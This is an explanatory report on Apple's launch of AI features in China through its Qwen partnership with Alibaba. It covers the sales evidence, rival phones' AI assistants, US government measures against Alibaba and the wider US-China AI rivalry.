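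Apple did less well in phone shipments than in revenue, however. IDC's figures imply that it shipped about 10.3 million iPhones, roughly half a million fewer than a year earlier. It gained market share because the overall market shrank faster. Revenue could still rise because Apple raised prices and sold more Macs, and because its revenue figure also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Other firms' estimates differ somewhat. Counterpoint put the market's decline at 10%, Huawei's share at 21.3% and Apple's at 19.5%, according to 金融界's *中国智能手机三季度出货量降10%，创2012年以来同期新低* (2026). Like IDC, Counterpoint ranked Huawei first and Apple second. Omdia counted 59.3 million phones and a 12% decline, according to Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013*.

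### What did rivals' phones already offer?

By the time the CAC cleared the seven services in July 2026, other phone makers already offered buyers in China most of what Apple was preparing to launch. Samsung had sold phones with Galaxy AI in China since early 2024, using Baidu's models for some text features. Oppo's phones could remove objects from photos and summarise calls and documents. Xiaomi's assistant, Xiao Ai, could answer questions about what was on the screen.

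The bigger difference was in assistants that act across apps, which Apple's first Chinese release lacks. Such an assistant can call functions provided by the apps' makers, which is reliable but requires their cooperation. Or it can look at the screen and tap the buttons itself.

Huawei relied mainly on cooperation with app developers. In 2025 it introduced a system that lets its assistant, Xiaoyi, pass tasks to AI agents they built. Vivo had shown PhoneGPT, an agent that could carry out errands such as ordering coffee, in October 2024. Xiaomi, Oppo and Samsung also offered some actions in selected apps.

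Nubia and ByteDance went furthest. In December 2025 they released the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan trial phone with an assistant based on ByteDance's Doubao. A user could ask where a product was cheapest, and the assistant would open several shopping apps, search each one and compare prices.

Within days, users reported trouble logging in to WeChat on the phone. ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games. App owners have good reasons to resist, since an assistant that can tap any button can also make payments or read private messages, and its users see fewer advertisements. Apple would face the same resistance with Siri AI in China, even with the regulator's approval.

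A small-volume trial phone could not have taken many customers from Apple, but it showed Chinese buyers what an AI phone could do. An iPhone that rewrites emails and makes custom emoji may look modest by comparison, so the features in Apple's first release are more likely to remove a disadvantage than to give people a new reason to choose one.

### Do people buy phones for their AI?

Sales of the iPhone 18 Pro provide a rough test. Ma and Wang reported figures from Counterpoint's weekly tracker that compare the first three weeks of iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max sales with the same period for the iPhone 17 Pro series. Sales rose 3.1% worldwide and 29% in China but fell in the US and Japan. Assuming China accounted for a quarter of the earlier models' sales, sales elsewhere fell by about 5.5%.

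American buyers could use a test version of Siri AI from September, while buyers in mainland China had no Apple Intelligence. Growth in China alongside a decline in the US is the opposite of the pattern Cook described in January 2025. Counterpoint credited the growth in China to better early supply than the year before and price increases on competing Chinese flagships. It blamed the declines in the US and Japan on the new iPhones' higher prices.

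Comparing countries has the same weakness here as in Cook's example, because Siri AI may have prevented an even larger fall in the US. But if a price rise or a better supply of phones can completely hide Siri AI's effect, that effect is probably not very large.

Surveys could help if they made people weigh AI against other things. Someone asked whether they want AI on their phone has little reason to say no. A more informative survey would have people choose between phones that differ in price, battery life, camera and AI features, so that researchers could calculate how much extra they would pay for the AI. Even then, people may not buy what they choose in a survey.

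Sales may also rise only slightly when Apple launches the features. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or newer will get them free with a software update, so only people with older iPhones or other brands will have a new reason to buy. Some owners of the newer iPhones may have bought them because Apple had promised the features, in which case Apple has already made those sales.

### What does Apple expect, and what would show an effect?

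Apple's executives have been positive about China in general but have given no figure for how much the AI features will add to sales there. On the July 2026 earnings call, Cook said Apple was working to bring the first features to China and had more work to do on Siri AI there, according to 凤凰网.

On the November call, John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive on 1 September, said Apple was very pleased with its performance in China. He credited the iPhone first and the Mac second. Before the AI features arrived, Apple had a record number of iPhone upgrades in mainland China for a September quarter, according to the translated transcript on 东方财富网.

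Apple expects total revenue to grow by 7% to 10% in the December quarter, according to Wallstreetcn. That would be slower than the 12% that Apple (2026) reported for the September quarter, and the forecast does not address China separately.

It will be hard to judge the features' effect on sales from the December results. If Apple releases iOS 27.3 in the days after 7 December, the features will have been available for less than three weeks of the quarter. Revenue will also be compared with an exceptional $25.5 billion a year earlier. The iPhone Duo makes the effect even harder to isolate, because some early buyers complained of stiff hinges and cracked inner screens, and Apple cannot say when supply will meet demand. If Apple cannot deliver the phone people want, extra demand for its AI will not increase sales.

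The quarter ending in March 2027 will be the first full one with the features. Even then, revenue will be a poor measure of their effect. One percentage point of extra growth in Greater China is worth about $800 million a year, but quarterly growth has swung by far more than one point for other reasons.

Weekly phone sales in the mainland would be more useful. Suppose sales grow 5% year over year in the two months before the release and 9% in the two months after it, an improvement of four percentage points. If growth in Taiwan, where people already have Apple Intelligence, improves by one point over the same period, the new features could account for the other three. Researchers would also have to allow for subsidies, holiday discounts and new phones from Huawei.

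It would also help to know which phones the buyers owned before. People upgrading from an old iPhone may only be buying sooner than they would have anyway. A rise in people switching from Huawei, Vivo or Xiaomi soon after the release, without a price cut or a new iPhone to explain it, would be much better evidence that Apple had been losing customers because its phones lacked AI features.

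## What does the deal mean for the rivalry between the United States and China?

The deal probably makes little difference to which country leads in AI. American critics feared that it would give Alibaba data, money and customers. But Alibaba has promised not to train on the data, the money looks small for a company of its size, and the customers are in mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. As of 7 December 2026, none of the US measures against Alibaba stops Apple from offering Qwen there. But Washington has become much tougher on Alibaba since 2025, and further measures could disrupt the partnership.

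### What did Washington ask Apple?

In early 2025, officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China asked senior Apple executives and lobbyists about the deal's terms, what data Apple would share with Alibaba, and whether Apple would make any legal commitments to Chinese regulators. At a meeting with the committee in March, the executives could not answer most of these questions, according to a New York Times report reposted in ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025). Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment.

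Congressional officials were alarmed that Apple had asked Chinese regulators for approval at all. They worried that the company might make concessions or sign an agreement that would subject it to Chinese law.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democratic member of the House Intelligence Committee, called Apple's lack of openness "extremely disturbing". He described Alibaba as a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and warned that the company would collect data to refine its models. The deal covers iPhone users in China, and Krishnamoorthi's statement was about them, so iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns* is misleading when it says lawmakers were worried about the data of US citizens.

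The iPhone asks users before it sends anything to Qwen. Apple's Shanghai company registered the service, which gave it duties under Chinese law, much as the congressional officials had feared. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has disclosed the price, or whether Apple made further commitments to the regulators.

### How has the US government treated Alibaba since then?

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping China's military with operations against US targets. Alibaba denied it.

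On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that aid China's military, then withdrew the updated list minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). President Trump was expected to visit China that April. The Pentagon added both companies again on 8 June, and this time they stayed on the list. Slaughter and Smith (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, counted 65 additions in all. Both of Apple's Chinese AI partners were on the list five weeks before the CAC announced Apple's clearance.

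The list is called the 1260H list, after a section of a US defence law. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon included Alibaba on the grounds that it is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages China's state-owned assets, and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry, the MIIT.

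Alibaba sued the US Defense Department on 23 June. It said that it has an independent board, holds no military licence and has no relationship with the state assets commission. It argued that it deals with the MIIT because every company in China must, including American ones. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) quotes its petition: "A regulator is not an affiliate." Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also denied that Alibaba was part of any military-civil fusion strategy.

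The argument about the MIIT has merit, because Apple itself needs that ministry's permits to sell iPhones in China, and no one considers Apple part of the Chinese defence industry. But the Pentagon may have evidence of closer ties than ordinary regulation, and the court has not yet decided whether the listing is justified.

Other Chinese companies have had mixed results in court. The drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 and appealed. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won a preliminary injunction on 7 August 2026. The judge found factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). One of those reasons involved the state assets commission, as does one of the Pentagon's grounds against Alibaba. The ruling is encouraging for Alibaba, but it came from a different court and depended on facts about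 WuXi AppTec.

Alibaba has won on one point so far. Since 30 June, US law had barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company that hired a lobbyist who also worked for a blacklisted Chinese company, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained. Lobbying firms that also represented defence contractors therefore rushed to drop Alibaba. On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing the rule in Alibaba's case, but did not take the company off the blacklist, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026).

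Four weeks later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell US technology to anyone on the list, and the department will normally refuse one for sales to Apex. It cited a risk that Apex and six other companies were, or could become, involved in passing advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four of those six belong to Megaspeed, which rents out Nvidia chips. Apex had paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

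A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a normal deposit for renting computing power. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to fight the listing. The department's specific findings about Apex are not public.

| US list or rule | Alibaba's position on 7 December 2026 | Consequence for Apple's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Listed since 8 June, challenging it in court | No direct restriction |
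| Lobbying rule tied to that list | Judge halted enforcement on 26 October | None |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Apex listed since 23 November, but not the parent company | None known |
| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | No listing reported | None |

### Does any US law restrict the deal?

None of these measures bars Apple from connecting Chinese iPhones to Qwen. The 1260H list carries no direct sanctions and mainly affects Pentagon contracts. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that from 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. This should not affect the iPhones the Pentagon buys, as long as Apple offers the Qwen extension only to users in China.

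Morrison Foerster considers a Treasury listing more likely now that Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list. A Treasury listing would stop Americans from investing in Alibaba and hurt its share price. It might make Apple reconsider, but it would not in itself ban the extension.

The Entity List would be more of a problem if the Commerce Department added Alibaba itself. The list restricts what American companies send to a listed company, not what they buy from it, so Apple might still be allowed to use Qwen. But Apple could need a licence to share software or technical information with Alibaba's engineers, which would make it hard for the two companies to maintain a joint product.

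Washington can also stop a deal without a law. In 2022 political pressure made Apple give up a plan to buy memory chips from the Chinese company YMTC. So far such pressure has not made Apple give up Qwen, and Apple has a stronger reason to resist this time. Apple could buy memory chips from other countries, but only a Chinese company could realistically take ChatGPT's place in mainland China.

### How did Washington react to the approval and the launch?

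Two weeks after the CAC published its list, six senators from both parties wrote to Tim Cook about memory chips, not Qwen. Apple was negotiating with two Chinese suppliers, YMTC and CXMT, because of a worldwide shortage. The senators urged Apple not to use the suppliers' chips even in devices sold only in China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026). Both suppliers are on the 1260H list, as are Alibaba and Baidu.

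The senators argued that limiting the chips to China would not last, because once Apple had approved a part for its products, it could extend it worldwide with "a single procurement decision". Apple could in theory also switch on the Qwen extension in other countries with a software update. But it has less reason to do so, because it already has ChatGPT and Gemini outside China, while the shortage gives it a reason to use Chinese chips everywhere.

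Members of Congress were also worried about Chinese models in American products. In April 2026, two House committees opened an investigation into the growing use of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. They singled out Airbnb and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, for building products on Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Apple's case differs because its American customers do not get Qwen.

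Congress has not necessarily accepted the deal. The senators' reasoning about Chinese chips would apply just as well to a Chinese AI model, and some of their colleagues had objected to the partnership the year before. But neither the letter nor the investigation was aimed at the Qwen extension, and Apple went ahead with its launch plans in October.

### Does the deal improve Alibaba's models?

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarized the critics' case to the New York Times: "We just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster." Apple could help Alibaba by providing data, money or expertise.

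Alibaba has promised not to train on what iPhone owners type, which critics had expected it to do. Even if it keeps this promise, it can learn things from the traffic, such as which kinds of question people ask and when they give up on an answer. But it could learn the same things from its own Qwen app, and it has improved its models quickly without any iPhone traffic. It released Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, only two months after its previous flagship (Nusca, 2026, *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*).

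The promise is hard for outsiders to check. Breaking it would give Alibaba a large supply of real requests, including photos and documents. These would be useful but probably not decisive, since Alibaba has many other sources of Chinese text.

Yang reported that Catherine Lim, a Bloomberg analyst, wrote in May 2025 that American resistance to the deal threatened Alibaba's cloud revenue, and that Alibaba might delay spending on research and infrastructure until the position was clearer. This supports the critics because it implies the deal would lead Alibaba to invest more in AI. But Alibaba kept releasing new models during the 14 months of uncertainty that followed, so its research evidently did not depend on Apple.

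The sums also look modest. Justifying a $5 billion rise in Alibaba's market value would take $250 million of extra yearly profit, about half of what Apex paid Megaspeed in a single deposit for computing power. If Washington wants to slow Alibaba, restricting its access to chips should matter far more than restricting its access to iPhone owners.

The critics have a better case about expertise, although they said less about it. Allen pointed out that Apple has an interest in improving Alibaba's AI, because better AI makes iPhones easier to sell in China. According to Reuters, Apple has since trained a model for China with Alibaba's support. Engineers who work together learn from each other, and Alibaba's promise about user data does not cover what they learn. Apple is very experienced at making models run on phones, and Alibaba could use that expertise in its work for Chinese phone makers.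 Nobody outside the companies knows how much Apple shared, so the risk is plausible but unconfirmed.

The House committees investigating Chinese models are concerned that Chinese companies copy American models through unauthorised distillation, which means training on the American models' answers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). If the committees are right, Chinese companies have a much more direct way to catch up than a partnership with Apple.

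### Does it give Alibaba Apple's reach?

The Qwen extension puts Alibaba's model inside Siri and the iPhone's writing tools, where people can use it without looking for an app. This placement is valuable, but users have to turn the extension on, and only those in mainland China with a recent iPhone can.

Apple's choice mostly helps Alibaba against its Chinese competitors and takes few users from American ones, because an iPhone owner in Shanghai who does not use Qwen is likely to use Doubao, DeepSeek or another Chinese chatbot. For the same reason, it does little to expose new people to Chinese censorship, which was another worry in Washington.

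Success in China could help Alibaba abroad. Foreign companies may trust Qwen more because Apple chose it, and some may then buy Alibaba's cloud services. This is probably Alibaba's most valuable gain from the deal, but nobody has measured it, and Qwen was already very popular with developers worldwide.

### Does it set a precedent for censorship?

Apple's critics have a stronger case on censorship. To launch in China, Apple had to accept government tests of its model's political answers and put a filter on the phone. Other governments can now see that Apple will adapt its AI to a censor's requirements if the market is big enough. A country that wants its own list of forbidden subjects could ask Apple to do the same there.

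Apple's 2018 iCloud arrangement in China had already shown how far the company would go to comply with Chinese law. Few other governments could make similar demands successfully, because few have China's combination of a huge market, a developed testing system and domestic companies ready to replace a foreign supplier. There is no sign so far that Apple has offered any other government a censored version of its AI.

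The New York Times' sources also feared that if Apple's deal went through, it would set a precedent for more American companies to help Chinese AI providers find users, and that improvements to the models would eventually reach China's military. Each step is possible, but each one weakens the link between the deal and the military. Chinese military researchers can also use the published versions of Qwen without Apple's help.

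### Would it help the United States if Apple withdrew?

Apple's defenders can point out that Alibaba gives many of its models away, so Apple could not have stopped their spread by choosing another partner. Alibaba said in August 2026 that developers had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Developers had also built more than 300,000 other models from Qwen.

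Three billion downloads in six months is about 16 million a day, which cannot all come from different people. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Alibaba also supplied its own total and may not have counted the same way as Hugging Face. Still, Alibaba is well ahead in downloads, and Hugging Face described Qwen as part of developers' "default workflow".

Qwen's downloads are a good reason not to fear that Apple will spread Chinese AI around the world, but they do little to ease the worries about data and money. Unlike the iPhone extension, a downloaded Qwen model sends Alibaba no requests, and it may earn the company nothing.

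Defenders also argued that without Alibaba, Apple would lose customers to Huawei and Xiaomi. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée said in May 2025 that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" from abandoning the deal. If so, an American company would lose sales, and its former customers would still use Chinese AI, but on Chinese phones.

This argument has weakened since then because Apple's sales in China recovered without any of the features. Withdrawal would probably not have been a disaster. Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, was more accurate in 2025 when he said that people would still buy iPhones but Apple would find it harder to sell them. He also noted that Alibaba, a major online retailer, could help market iPhones, which gives Apple another reason to stay on good terms with it.

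Even if Apple lost little by withdrawing, the United States seems unlikely to gain much. Alibaba would lose a prestigious customer and one channel to Chinese users, but keep its models, cloud business and own app. Withdrawal would make more sense as a matter of principle, for people who think an American company should not help run a censored service, than as a way to slow Chinese AI.

### What did Beijing gain by approving Apple?

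The CAC registered Apple and Samsung on the same day as five Chinese phone makers. It gave no reasons for its timing, so any account of Beijing's motives is inference.

The deal helped Beijing in several ways. At a time when it wants foreign investment, Beijing could show foreign companies that they may offer AI in China if they follow the rules. No Chinese phone maker could complain that a foreign competitor had got ahead. The regulator brought AI on foreign phones under the same tests and filters as AI on Chinese ones. Apple's need for a local chatbot also gave a Chinese company a customer that other AI suppliers would like to have.

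The approval came at a tense moment. Apple's filing is dated 8 July, a month after the Pentagon listed Alibaba. On 22 June, Beijing had announced sanctions on ten American companies with military connections. It could also have punished Apple for the Pentagon's decision by keeping it waiting, but it chose to retaliate against defence companies instead. That fits a policy of keeping security disputes from damaging business, though the CAC may simply have finished its work on on-device models that month.

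The approval came before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in the United States, but the timing is weak evidence that it was a gesture to Washington. There was a summit or a planned visit in April, September and November 2026, so an approval in almost any month would have come shortly before or after one. A gesture to Washington also would not explain why a South Korean company and five Chinese ones were on the same list. Nor had the 2025 trade truce brought the quick approval that MacRumors thought possible.

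Washington's timing was just as hard to interpret. The Pentagon withdrew its first listing of Alibaba two months before Trump's expected trip to China, which looks like an attempt to avoid a quarrel, though the Pentagon never said so.

### Do China's proposed export controls affect the deal?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

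The Qwen extension should be largely unaffected. It serves people in mainland China, and Alibaba does not need to give Apple a copy of Qwen to answer their questions. If a user asks Qwen something while visiting Japan, that would appear to count as access through an app.

The controls could matter for the model that Apple reportedly trained with Alibaba's support. If Alibaba gave Apple unpublished training methods or model weights, taking them to California might count as exporting a listed technology. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Apple could avoid the problem by keeping the work in China, but that would make it harder to use what it learned there in products sold elsewhere.

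### Is AI splitting into a Chinese and an American version?

Like Apple, other foreign companies have separate AI partners for China. Samsung uses Google's Gemini in much of the world, but in China it has used Baidu's models and reportedly an on-device model from ModelBest. Tesla offers the chatbot Grok in its American cars, but its August 2025 terms of use for China named Doubao and DeepSeek as the models behind its voice assistant.

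| Company | Main outside AI partners elsewhere | Partners in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | OpenAI, Google | Alibaba, Baidu |
| Samsung | Google | Baidu, ModelBest |
| Tesla | xAI | ByteDance, DeepSeek |

All three companies chose Chinese AI for their Chinese customers, although they come from two countries and sell different products. Regulation therefore explains their choice better than anything specific to Apple. A foreign company that builds on a registered Chinese model can usually take the shorter approval route, and no popular American chatbot is available in China.

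The split between the two countries covers chatbots and assistants, but not the whole phone. A Chinese iPhone has the same hardware as an American one, and most of its AI features run on a model that Apple calls its own. If Apple adapted that model from one it uses elsewhere, the two versions share much of their technology. There is also a third version, since iPhone owners in the European Union have ChatGPT but not Siri AI.

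The split is also uneven. Chinese models are easy to use abroad because anyone can download them, and American companies such as Airbnb have built products on them. The leading American models mostly run on their owners' servers, so either government can cut off access. China keeps ChatGPT out, and Washington briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, as Rai noted. An American developer can therefore choose between Qwen and its American rivals, but Qwen is the only chatbot that an iPhone owner in Shanghai can turn on in Siri.
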